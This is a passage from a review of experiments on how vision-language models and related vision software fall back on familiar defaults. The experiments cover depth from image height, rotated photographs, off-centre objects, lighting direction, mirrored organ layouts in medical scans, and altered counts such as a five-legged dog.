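Using a larger model does not reliably fix the problem either. Zou and Marttinen tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL on indoor photographs in which the nearer object was higher. The versions with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters answered 68.8%, 75.0% and 69.4% correctly, respectively. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with special training in spatial reasoning also remained vulnerable, scoring 51.8% and 32.4% on artificial scenes with misleading sizes and heights. Qwen3-VL-235B, which is far larger than any of these, nearly closed the gap in the tunnel but still had a gap of more than 30 points on EmbSpatial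 photographs.

### Whether counter photographs are simply harder

The EmbSpatial counter photographs may be difficult for reasons unrelated to height, which would make Qwen3-VL-235B's two results easier to reconcile. The model missed more than a quarter of even the consistent questions on EmbSpatial. On CV-Bench, which offers two options instead of four, it answered 98.1% of the consistent and 90.8% of the counter examples correctly. An object that breaks the rule is often on a shelf or hanging from something, and its distance may be harder for anyone to judge.

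The method of sorting also matters, because Min and colleagues compared the centres of the objects, while the geometry applies to the points where objects touch the ground. Take a camera like the one above and a fridge 1.8 metres tall, standing 3 metres away. Its centre appears 200 pixels below the horizon. The centre of a 0.3-metre footstool 5 metres away appears 270 pixels below it. The nearer fridge has the higher centre, so the pair counts as a counter example. Yet the fridge meets the floor 500 pixels below the horizon and the footstool 300, so a viewer who compared those points would get the order right. Some counter examples therefore contradict the cue only when it is applied to the objects' centres.

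Zou and Marttinen controlled several of these factors. They took photographs with measured depth and kept only pairs in which one object was at least 0.4 metres and 20% farther away than the other. The two objects hardly overlapped, and in the pairs with misleading heights they also had similar apparent sizes. Accuracy still fell from 89.2% on consistent pairs to 75.0% on those with misleading heights for Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 86.2% to 46.5% for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. Part of the fall may come from the loss of the size cue, because the nearer object also looked larger in the consistent pairs.

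Difficulty alone should push a two-choice score towards 50%, so scores well below that suggest a systematic error. Gemma-4-12B was right on only 39.6% of the 144 photographs with misleading heights, which is hard to attribute to chance. In Zou and Marttinen's artificial scenes, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B scored 7.4%, so it nearly always named the wrong object. These scenes are an extreme test, because the objects can float above the floor and a viewer has to use cues such as haze and shading to judge their distance. Even so, if the floating objects had merely confused the model, it would have guessed instead of following their height.

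Zou and Marttinen tested eleven models, and height in the picture misled eight of them more than object size did. This fits the photographs, where the lower object was nearer in 76.3% of clear cases and the larger object was nearer in only 58.1%. The models may have learned to weight each cue roughly by its reliability, which is sensible on average but still produces errors whenever the more reliable cue is wrong.

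### Results from late 2026

Stronger commercial models make far fewer of these errors, but their errors follow the same pattern. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on CV-Bench's 600 questions about which of two objects is closer. Dan sorted the photographs by the bottom edge of each object, which indicates distance more accurately than the centre does. The lower object was farther away in 88 photographs.

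| Model | All 600 photographs | Loss where the lower object is farther |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.2% | 10 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | 18 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.7% | 22 points |

The 88 photographs make up 15% of the set but account for 60% to 82% of each model's errors. Accuracy on them was roughly 90%, 80% and 77%, so all three models were usually right despite the misleading height. Dan did not adjust for other differences between the photographs and treats the losses in accuracy as an upper limit on the cue's influence.

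In a small extra test, Dan rendered scenes in which some objects stood on plain, visible pedestals, so that a nearer object could appear higher than a farther one. On the 16 questions where height was misleading, two of the models answered all 16 correctly and the third got 15 right. Dan suggests that the errors in photographs come from scenes where it is hard to see what the objects are standing on.

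How close two objects appear in the picture can also stand in for their real distance. CV-Bench has another 600 questions about which of two objects is closer to a third, and in 80.2% of them the right answer is the object that looks closer to the third in the picture. On the 119 exceptions, Claude Opus 5.5 lost 19 points, Gemini 3.6 Flash 28 and GPT-5.5 48. GPT-5.5 chose the object that looked closer on nearly half of them.

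Ordering two objects by distance is easier than judging the space between them, which a robot must do before it drives through a gap. In one of Dan's rendered scenes, a cube spans 132 pixels and the gap between two other objects spans 60. The cube looks too wide only because it is nearer to the camera. On the ground, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so the cube would fit easily. All three models answered that it would not fit, but they all answered correctly when Dan added a map of the scene from above.

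On 120 such questions, the models scored 32 to 65 points lower on the half where the widths in the picture were misleading. GPT-5.5 answered 33% of that half correctly, which is below chance. These figures are for low reasoning effort. At high effort, GPT-5.5 reached 57% on that half, and Claude Opus 5.5's gap fell from 32 points to 10. The models did understand the question, since they answered 99% to 100% of all the benchmark's questions correctly when Dan supplied the objects' positions and sizes as numbers, along with an exact definition of each relation.

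Dan also had the models draw each scene from above, using only the picture. Most of the drawings had the objects in nearly the right order of distance but placed them too close together in depth. On a scale where 0 is a layout copied straight from the picture and 1 is the true layout, GPT-5.5's drawings scored −0.01 on scenes of medium difficulty and 0.12 on hard ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.07 and 0.37, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.60 and 0.63. People judging shapes on real ground score about 0.5, by Dan's reading of older experiments. The drawings poorly predicted which questions about gaps a model would get wrong, so the compressed layout may accompany those errors without causing them. They do show that a model can correctly name the nearer of two objects and still badly misjudge the space between them.

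## Experiments on orientation, framing and lighting

Turning a photograph upside down reverses the link between height in the image and distance. It also breaks the more basic regularity that people usually hold the camera level and look at pictures the right way up. Rotating an image is easy, and moving an object to the corner of the frame or mirroring a medical scan takes little more effort, but testing assumptions about light requires images that allow more than one interpretation.

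### Pictures turned on their side

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed models photographs at four rotations (0°, 90°, 180° and 270° counterclockwise) and asked them to identify the rotation. They cropped every photograph to a square so that the frame's shape would not reveal the answer, and discarded pictures that look much the same at any angle, such as tabletops seen from directly above. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a set of 50 photographs with relatively subtle cues, where guessing would average 25%.

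| | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95 | 57 | 3 | 15 |

The high scores on upright pictures mean little by themselves, because a model that called every picture upright would score 100% on them. The commercial models do more than that, since they also recognise most upside-down pictures, but they have trouble with pictures turned on their side.

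This pattern is strange for a model that measures angles, because 90° and 270° are opposite rotations, just as 0° and 180° are. A model that measured the angle with some error would confuse neighbouring rotations, such as 90° and 180°, before it confused opposite ones. A model that registered only how far a picture departs from upright could not distinguish 90° from 270°, because both are a quarter turn away. It would recognise that a picture was sideways, guess the direction, and average 50% over the two rotations. GPT-5 averages 50%, o3 46.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%.

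Changing the prompt often shifted the guesses from one direction to the other. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, it got 88% of the 90° pictures right and 3% of the 270° pictures. When o3 saw each picture beside three further-rotated copies, its score at 270° rose from 48% to 81%, but its score at 90° fell from 45% to 23%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, reaching 71% and 74% with the same copies and instructions for using them.

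Niu and colleagues then rotated 300 photographs a quarter turn each way and asked the models only for the direction. GPT-4o answered "counterclockwise" for 248 of the counterclockwise pictures and 259 of the clockwise ones, so its answer hardly depended on the picture. Nothing about photographs makes either direction more usual, so the preference probably comes from the words. GPT-5 did much better on this question. In the main test, GPT-5 often mistook sideways pictures for upright or upside-down ones, so its average of exactly 50% is partly a coincidence. GPT-4o fits the description of a model that detects something unusual without measuring the angle better than GPT-5 does.

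Further training helped with only one rotation. The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 photographs from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes, and its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose from about 5% to about 80%. At 90° and 270°, one score repeatedly rose as the other fell, as would happen if the model had learned to recognise sideways pictures but kept switching its answer between the two directions.

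As a workaround, the team turned each picture by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, asked GPT-4o how far each copy was rotated, subtracted the added turn from each answer and took the majority. One copy is always upright and another upside down, and GPT-4o handles both well. With this method, its accuracy was between 80% and 88% for every rotation, which was much higher than before on sideways pictures but slightly lower on upright and upside-down ones. The method takes four questions per picture and assumes that the rotation is a multiple of 90°, which would not hold for a camera on a tumbling drone.

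Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) argue in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* that the image encoder preserves information about orientation. They rotated pictures in steps of one degree and trained linear probes to recover the angle from the encoders of four models. The average error stayed below 3°, although the complete models failed at the task. However, the team trained and tested each probe on rotations of the same picture, so nearly every test angle was one degree away from an angle in the training data. The encoder's output evidently changes in a regular way as a picture turns, but it remains open whether it also contains a general signal for "turned left" that a language model could use on a new picture.

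The newest models in RotBench are more than a year old, but two later results suggest that the weakness did not disappear straight away. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 compared two images of an object, the second turned by 15°, and identified the turn correctly in only one condition. When the object had turned downwards, the model answered "up" and explained that the top part was visible. *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to report which way objects face. Its errors rose to roughly 84° on sideways pictures, which the paper attributes to reliance on upright scenes.

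### Objects away from the centre

Photographers put their subject near the middle of the frame and make it large. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured this habit in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to train many image classifiers. The labelled objects filled about half the picture on average and rarely appeared in the corners.

To test the consequences, the team cut the objects out, filled the holes with generated background and pasted each object back at one of three sizes, either in the centre or in the top right corner. The background came from either the same picture or a different one. The table shows the percentage of objects that one classifier named correctly. Its developers had first trained it with CLIP, a method of matching pictures to captions that was also used to train the encoders of several vision-language models. On unaltered photographs,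 the classifier was correct 81.9% of the time.

| Share of the picture filled | Own background: centre / corner | Other background: centre / corner |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 44.8 / 39.4 | 7.2 / 5.6 |
| 14% | 63.7 / 58.8 | 28.6 / 25.5 |
| 25% | 71.3 / 70.5 | 46.4 / 47.9 |

Moving an object to the corner reduced this classifier's accuracy by at most about five points, while shrinking it lowered accuracy by 26 to 42 points. Some of the loss from shrinking comes from lost detail, because a smaller object has fewer pixels. Changing the background avoids that problem because the object's pixels stay the same. This change reduced accuracy on the smallest centred objects from 44.8% to 7.2%, so most of the correct answers had depended on the surroundings. A classifier that has learned to expect sea lions near water, for example, does worse when they appear elsewhere.

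In one case, better training made a classifier more dependent on an object's position. A ResNet-50 whose developers had varied its training pictures more heavily scored 80.3% on ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% for the basic version. But when medium-sized objects on another background were moved from the centre to the corner, the improved version's accuracy fell by 13 points and the basic version's by only one. The standard test on ordinary photographs did not reveal this difference.

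Szabó and Horváth (2023) had earlier found a far larger effect of position in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*. They mapped the objects in COCO, found them concentrated in the middle of the pictures, and then shifted 100 ImageNet pictures so that the objects lay at the edge. A ResNet-50 that scored 72.1% on the ordinary ImageNet test got only 5% of the shifted pictures right. In the experiment by Fatima and colleagues, the basic ResNet-50 lost less than two points when an object filling a quarter of the picture moved to the corner against its own background.

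Much of the difference is probably due to how the pictures were shifted. Szabó and Horváth wrapped their pictures round, so that whatever left the frame on one side reappeared on the other, with a seam where the old edges met. They argue that the seam was harmless because smaller shifts, which also produce one, had little effect on the answers. However, their sample was small, with a hundred pictures from ten classes, and pasting the same object in two places is the cleaner comparison. Retraining on shifted pictures raised the score at the edge from 5% to 61%, but the network may have learned to handle seams as well as objects at the edge.

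Photographer bias also explains little of how detectors, the programs that draw boxes around objects, react to very small shifts. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, moved pictures by at most one pixel. They compared each detector's overall score when every picture was in its most favourable position with its score when every picture was in its least favourable one. The score is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. On COCO, the gap was 5.1, 6.4 and 8.1 points for three detectors. They then retrained the detectors on aerial photographs, in which objects have no usual place in the frame. The gap shrank only to 4.8, 5.8 and 5.8 points, although it should have almost vanished if photographers' habits had caused the sensitivity.

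Part of the sensitivity to an object's position comes from the networks themselves, which shrink the image in stages and can lose information about exact positions. Smoothing the signal before each reduction cut the sensitivity by about 30%. A model may therefore react to an object's position without having learned a regularity of its training images.

### Bumps, dents and the direction of light

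Shading alone cannot distinguish a bump from a dent. For a matt surface without cast shadows, brightness depends on the angle between the surface and the light. If the surface rises with slope $p$ towards the right and slope $q$ towards the top of the picture, and the light comes from the direction $(l_x, l_y, l_z)$, where $l_z$ points towards the viewer, the brightness is

$$I = \rho\,\frac{-p\,l_x - q\,l_y + l_z}{\sqrt{p^2 + q^2 + 1}},$$

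where $\rho$ is the share of light that the surface reflects. Turning a bump into a dent reverses the signs of $p$ and $q$. Moving the light to the opposite side reverses the signs of $l_x$ and $l_y$. The two changes cancel, so every pixel keeps its brightness, and only an assumption about the light can favour one of the two shapes.

Han, Zickler and Nishino (2024), in *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion*, tested several shape-estimation programs on images of this kind. Two of the programs, Marigold and Wonder3D, derive from the image generator Stable Diffusion. On average, their estimates were consistent with light from above, which people also assume. On two of the test surfaces, they tended to produce dents where Depth Anything, a program trained on 62 million images, produced bumps. Dents were the shapes consistent with light from above, so Depth Anything must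 have had some other bias on those surfaces. A bias towards shapes that bulge outwards, like the one found in young children, would fit, but two surfaces are too few to establish it.

The team's own program learned from patches of 16 by 16 pixels, cut from about 8,000 computer-generated images of 400 objects under random light directions. In repeated runs on the same ambiguous image, it sometimes produced a bump and sometimes a dent, because the team had added bump and dent versions of the same patches to its training data. Wonder3D produced only one of the two or a nearly flat surface. The comparison suggests that a preference for light from above comes from training pictures in which light usually comes from above, though the programs also differed in design.

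These images can reveal a prior but not a default, because nothing in them contradicts the assumption about light, so a program that follows it has made no mistake. People drop the assumption when a faint shadow contradicts it, but the experiment did not test whether Marigold or Wonder3D would do the same. It also did not include a vision-language model. A picture of dents lit by a visible lamp on the floor would test whether such a model drops the assumption.

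### Organs on their usual sides

If the conditions for a default are right, models should judge left and right less accurately for organs, which have usual sides, than for arbitrary objects. Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Your other Left!*, tested this with slices from abdominal CT scans, which they rotated and flipped at random. They asked questions such as "Is the liver to the right of the stomach?" and told the models to answer from the image, not from knowledge of anatomy. The correct answer was "yes" half of the time.

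All four models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The team then marked the left-right answers a second time, against textbook anatomy instead of the picture:

| Model | Agreement with the picture | Agreement with the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 75.7% |
| Pixtral | 50.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| Janus Pro | 49.0% | 49.3% |

GPT-4o may have agreed with the textbook only because it used "right" as radiologists do, despite its instructions. Radiologists mean the patient's right, which a standard scan shows on the left of the picture. Another experiment largely avoids this ambiguity. The team put a letter on each of the two organs and asked either "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?" or "Is the letter A below the letter B?" Removing the organ names raised GPT-4o's best score from 59.7% to over 85%. Pixtral, which did best with coloured dots,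 improved from 55.2% to over 75%.

The pictures, markers and correct answers were the same in both versions, so the anatomical names themselves lowered accuracy. Some of the gain without them may come from the simpler wording, since the model no longer has to connect an organ with a letter. Even so, GPT-4o could evidently compare two positions in a scan, but mostly failed to when the question mentioned anatomy. Janus Pro and Llama 3.2 also struggled with markers on a blank white image, so their failures are weak evidence about the effect of anatomy. Models can also favor one side outside medical scans. Cui and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "left" to 71.0% of left-right questions about other pictures, although "left" was correct for only 47.8%.

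In about one person in 10,000, the organs of the chest and abdomen form a mirror image of the usual layout, a condition called situs inversus. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) paired real images of this and other rare anatomy with images of ordinary anatomy. When shown a patient whose heart points to the right, most models answered that it points to the left. Across all the variants, most of which don't involve left and right, the average accuracy of 25 models fell from 71% on ordinary anatomy to 28% on rare anatomy. The accuracy of three medical students fell only from 91% to 83%, so the images were legible.

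When the prompt warned that rare anatomy was possible, most of the models in that comparison improved only modestly, by 4 to 14 points on the rare cases. When "unsure" was an option, leading models chose it no more often for the rare images (2.5%) than for the ordinary ones (3.1%).

Specialised software can depend on position even more heavily. TotalSegmentator, which Wolf and colleagues used to locate the organs in their scans, outlines 117 structures. Its developers left mirrored scans out of its training, because a mirrored left kidney looks like a right kidney and would have the wrong label. Rassekh (2026), in *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS*, mirrored 180 CT scans, ran the program, mirrored its output back and compared the result with the output for the original scan. The measure was the Dice score,

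$$D = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

which is 1 if the two outlines $A$ and $B$ coincide and 0 if they do not overlap at all.

The heart and the spinal cord, which lie near the middle of the body, scored about 0.90 and 0.97. The liver scored between 0.36 and 0.40, and the spleen scored 0.000 in all three collections of scans. In one example, the program swapped the labels of the liver and the spleen. A second program, CADS, produced nearly the same scores on 120 of the scans, although its training set was about eighteen times as large and included TotalSegmentator's. Neither program is a vision-language model. Only a training experiment could show that the missing mirrored scans caused the failure. Both programs returned their outlines without any warning, so a doctor or another program using the outlines would have had no reason to doubt them.

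In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked newer vision-language models to draw boxes around organs. Some models confused the two sides on chest X-rays, while others did not. GPT-5.5 answered 84.8% of a set of closed questions about anatomy correctly when it saw the full image, but only 66.8% when it saw just an accurate crop of the relevant organ. It was therefore using the surroundings, which a viewer needs to tell left from right.

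An ordinary test would almost never catch a model that assumes the usual organ layout. There is about a 90% chance that a random sample of 1,000 patients includes nobody with situs inversus. The consequences for the exceptional patient can be serious. Wolf and colleagues note that radiologists' mistakes about location have led to operations on the wrong side. *Myocardial Perfusion Spect Imaging in Dextrocardia* describes a similar error in scans of blood flow to the heart. If the heart is reversed and the operator uses the standard analysis, the software treats the wall between the two sides of the heart as an outer wall and can report a defect in a healthy heart.

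Doctors can miss reversed organs too. According to *Dextrocardia With Situs Inversus in a COVID-19 Patient*, chest X-rays of these patients often pass as normal because the doctor first looks at the film the wrong way round. It can even be reasonable to assume that the film is reversed. Suppose a technician flips one film in 1,000. A heart on the unusual side is then ten times as likely to come from a flipped film as from a patient with reversed organs, if nothing else in the picture shows which it is. A legible side marker does show which it is, and a model that still reports the usual side is relying on a default.

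### How the evidence compares

The anatomical tests are the best evidence for a default. Removing the organ names from the question changed GPT-4o's answers even though the image stayed the same, and its left-right answers had leaned towards the textbook arrangement. But this evidence is old. The test used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and newer results show that models now vary.

The 2025 models certainly failed at judging orientation, since people found the same pictures easy, but most of this failure looks like a missing skill rather than a data default. Photographs turned to the left are no more common than photographs turned to the right, so a model that confuses the two is not choosing the more common answer. The framing experiments are large and well controlled, but they tested classifiers and detectors, not vision-language models, and they suggest that the background around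 small objects causes more of the errors than the centre of the frame does. The evidence on lighting is the thinnest. It covers only a few ambiguous surfaces, and no experiment measured how often a model ignored a visible clue to the light.

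## Experiments on familiar things with one feature changed

Reversed organs are rare, so a test of unusual anatomy depends on finding real patients. Researchers can create exceptions themselves when they test everyday things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a picture of a dog. Training is likely to make models default to reporting the usual number of familiar parts and the objects that a scene normally contains, and such pictures test for both defaults.

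### One leg too many

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built VLMBias, a benchmark of 464 pictures, each in three sizes. For the animals, they had the model o4-mini list 100 well-known species and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to draw each one from the side, then to add a leg. They checked the results by hand and kept 91 animals whose legs were clearly countable: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also used image generators to alter the logos on cars and shoes. They used ordinary code to draw the flags with one star or stripe too many or too few, the chess sets with one piece missing or replaced, and the game boards with an extra or missing row or column.

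The questions do not suggest an answer. For example, "How many legs does this animal have?" does not name the species. Some earlier tests put the false expectation in the question, as in "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?", so the wording could have caused the errors.

The researchers tested five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All of them correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures. On the benchmark, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual answer the researchers had written down in advance.

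| Kind of picture | Correct answers | Predicted usual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| National flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces at the start of a game | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Grids with one odd cell | 22.4% | 43.5% |

Among the animals, accuracy was 1.0% for birds and 2.5% for mammals. GPT-4.1 gave nearly all of the correct answers, while the other four models scored below 1%.

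The overall averages also include optical illusions, half of them in their classic form. The models answered correctly on 78.0% of the classic versions but only 23.7% of those redrawn to reverse the correct answer. Without the classic versions, the overall average would fall to about 13%. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) reports the same tendency to answer that an illusion holds even when the picture has been altered to break it.

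Vo and colleagues invented the patterns in their grids, so no training data could contain a usual answer for them. Even so, when one cell broke the pattern, the models often gave the number that the surrounding cells suggested. An expectation can therefore also come from the rest of the picture.

### What the bias rate measures

Vo and colleagues call the share of answers that match the predicted usual answer the bias rate. If $A$ is the accuracy and $B$ the bias rate on altered pictures, the share of errors that fall on the usual answer is

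$$\frac{B}{1-A}.$$

For the animals, this is $0.941/0.979$, or 96%. A model that counted badly would sometimes report three or six legs on a five-legged dog. Nearly all the wrong answers are four, which suggests a default.

The measure has a weakness here, because the usual number is only one away from the true number, so a model that overlooked one thin leg would also answer "four". Overlooking a detail cannot explain the errors on flags with a missing stripe, though, because the usual answer there is too high.

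A high bias rate also does not mean that a model could count correctly if it dropped the default. In one experiment, Vo and colleagues showed the models a four-legged and a five-legged animal with correct labels, then added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. o4-mini's share of usual answers fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, although some of its correct answers may be guesses, since "five" was the obvious alternative for a mammal.

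Removing the surroundings gives a similar result. Vo and colleagues cut the relevant object out of each photograph-like picture, and they removed or replaced the familiar background in the drawn pictures. Accuracy rose by 21 points, to 38.1%, and the bias rate fell by 41 points, to 35.1%. Roughly half of the usual answers that disappeared became correct and the other half became other errors, which grew from about 7% to 27% of all answers. So the models were also weak at counting, which was harder to see when they gave the usual answer.

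As the models wrote more before answering, their accuracy rose to about 40% and then declined, while usual answers kept becoming rarer. Vo and colleagues call the decline overthinking. However, models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so accuracy may have declined because the longest answers were about the hardest pictures.

Instructions helped little. Telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to check their answers raised it by 2.7. Marking the position of each item before giving a total helped more. Molmo-72B, which can do this, counted the animals' legs correctly 90.1% of the time when it used this method.

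### Pairs that differ in one count

Some counts in VLMBias are large, such as the 19 lines along each side of a Go board, and would be hard even without a misleading expectation. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) keeps most counts small. The researchers used an image generator to make an ordinary picture of a familiar subject, then had it change the number of one part and leave everything else alone. The results include a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels and a gecko with one leg. The researchers checked every picture by hand, and the final set has 554 pairs covering 379 subjects.

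Each question offers four numbers, including the true one and the usual one. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. They chose the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and one of the other two wrong numbers for 11.4%. The usual number accounted for 77% of these errors, compared with the 33% expected if the models had picked a wrong option at random.

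People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Each score comes from a majority vote among 25 people who had passed a screening test, so it hides individual mistakes. Even so, the scores show that the altered pictures were barely harder to read.

Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, scored highest on the altered pictures, at 64.6%. A developer who compared the models only on ordinary pictures would have chosen Claude Sonnet 5, even though it got more of the altered pictures wrong than Gemma-4-31B did.

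Accuracy also varied with the subject. For insects and other crawling creatures, models gave the correct number for 20% of the altered pictures and the usual number for 73%. For buildings, they gave the correct number for 82% and the usual number for only 9%. All insects have six legs, whereas cottages vary in their number of chimneys, so the comparison fits the idea that stronger regularities produce stronger defaults. Insects' legs are also thin and numerous, which must account for part of the difference.

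Alzahrani and colleagues tried four remedies. Each helped, but only slightly:

| Change | Models | Gain on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Warn that some pictures are altered | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Let the model reason before it answers | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Increase the weight of the relevant image tokens inside the model | 14 | 3.3 points |

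The last figure is an upper limit, because the researchers used hand-drawn boxes to find the relevant tokens and kept the best of twelve settings for each model.

The effect of model size is inconsistent. In most of the model families in CounterCount, larger versions did better on altered pictures and gave fewer usual answers. On VLMBias, the larger versions of two older families gave more usual answers. Qwen2.5-VL's rate of usual answers, for example, rose from 52.6% at 7 billion parameters to 67.9% at 72 billion.

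### Things that are missing or out of place

Models overlook missing parts more often than added ones. In CounterCount, they gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of pictures with parts removed, but for only 22% to 36% of pictures with parts added. A missing leg, unlike an extra tail, gives the model nothing visible that contradicts the default, so the model has to notice the absence.

The same happens with whole objects. Vo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Ye-Bin and colleagues erased common objects from ordinary scenes. Models often answered that the objects were still there.

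*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compares questions about whether something is present with questions about how many there are. Its altered pictures contradict the usual answer:

| Model and question | Original pictures: correct | Altered pictures: correct | Altered pictures: usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, presence | 97.1% | 57.7% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5, number | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
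| Claude Sonnet 4, presence | 88.8% | 62.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, number | 84.1% | 19.5% | 73.7% |

Both models relied on the usual answer much less when asked whether something was present than when asked how many there were. This fits the prediction that a default is stronger where the alternative takes more work.

Models tend to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions whatever the picture shows, which is why Alzahrani and colleagues avoided such questions. This habit complicates tests of whether an object is present. If someone has erased the sink from a picture of a bathroom, a model may still report a sink, either out of this habit or because it defaults to what bathrooms usually contain. Adding an unexpected object separates the two causes, because the default answer is then "no". A good test of presence therefore needs pictures with unexpected additions as well as pictures with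 things missing.

### Scenes that defy common sense

The ContraSense benchmark shows many objects in unlikely places, such as a wooden boat in a bathroom. To build it, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, had GPT-4.1 write descriptions that break common sense in at least one of five ways: unlikely settings, wrong colours, absurd sizes, floating objects and contradictory states such as burning ice. An image generator turned the descriptions into 18,000 candidates. Five experts removed mismatched pictures and questions that gave away their own answers, which left 4,698 items.

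Each picture has six questions, each with five options. The questions cover what the objects are, their colour, their number, how they relate to each other, whether they defy common sense, and which description captures the oddity. The main score for a picture is the score on its worst-answered question. If each answer is marked either right or wrong, the model gets credit for a picture only when all six answers are right.

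People scored 96.0%. GPT-4.1, the best of eight models, scored 60.0%, compared with 86.1% on a separate set of ordinary pictures. The other models scored between 36% and 54%. The strict scoring makes these gaps larger than they would be on single questions. If errors were independent, a model that answered 97.5% of single questions correctly would score 86%, and one that answered 92% correctly would score 61%. GPT-4.1's 26-point drop could therefore come from a drop of about six points in its accuracy on single questions.

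GPT-4.1 scored 62.3% on unlikely settings and 45.5% on contradictory functions or states. On a hand-picked set of questions directly about something unusual, it scored 45.0%, compared with 20% for guessing.

Lin and colleagues also ran a blind test, replacing the pictures with random noise. The models still averaged more than 95% on a common-sense question about the ordinary pictures. They did far worse on the matching question in ContraSense, so its text does not reveal the answers. But the result also makes the ordinary set a poor comparison, because one of its six questions hardly required a picture. Some of the drop in scores on ContraSense must come from losing those easy answers.

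Lin and colleagues' results are weaker evidence of defaults than those from VLMBias and CounterCount. The ordinary and unusual pictures in their study show different scenes, and they did not count how many wrong answers were the usual ones. Models may also get a picture such as a burning ice cube wrong because it is hard to interpret. The study tested no remedy, and the models in the November 2026 paper date from 2025 or earlier.

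### Results from newer models

Later models score higher on VLMBias, but their gains are uneven. GPT-5 averaged 30.7% when Vo and colleagues added it to their comparison. It counted chess pieces correctly 84.7% of the time and animals' legs only 4.8% of the time.

In 2026 the range of scores on VLMBias widened. The Chinese company ByteDance claims industry-leading results on the benchmark in its *Seed 2.0 Official Launch*, and its table of results for several models shows scores from 21.4% to 77.4%. The same models scored between 77% and 99% on the simple puzzles about circles and lines that models had failed in 2024. One model scored 84.2% on those puzzles but only 28% on VLMBias.

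CounterCount includes two commercial models from the summer of 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Both scored below the best open-weight models on the altered pictures, but they answered with reasoning switched off, so they might do better in normal use.

Gemini 3 Pro did better in a small trial reported in *Testing Gemini 3 Pro* (Batra, 2025), giving nine correct answers out of nine, including the number of legs on a six-legged cat. But only four of the nine pictures altered something familiar, all four were crude drawings, and the one of the cat included the words "Count carefully!" None of these results covers the flagship models released since September 2026, whose defaults may be weaker.

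### Whether the pictures are at fault

Nearly all of the altered animals and objects come from image generators, so the extra parts might be unclear or look like mistakes. Vo and colleagues tested this by showing their animals to 78 people for different lengths of time. After 0.2 seconds, people counted the legs correctly 50.0% of the time and gave the usual number 34.4% of the time. After two seconds, the figures were 93.8% and 5.0%. The pictures are therefore clear enough, and people also often give the usual number at first glance, but they rarely do once they have had time to look.

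Image generators also default to the familiar version. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four, which is one reason they had to check images by hand. They drew the flags with code, which avoids this problem, and the vision-language models still answered only 9.3% of the flag questions correctly.

A model might also see the fifth leg, take it for a drawing error and answer about dogs in general. This is a particular problem with another VLMBias question, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models wrongly answered "yes" about three-quarters of the time when the picture had been altered, but a puma is arguably a four-legged animal even if one picture shows it with five. The warning in CounterCount rules out this reading by telling models to count only what they see. It raised accuracy by just 4.3 points, so misunderstanding probably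 explains few of the errors.

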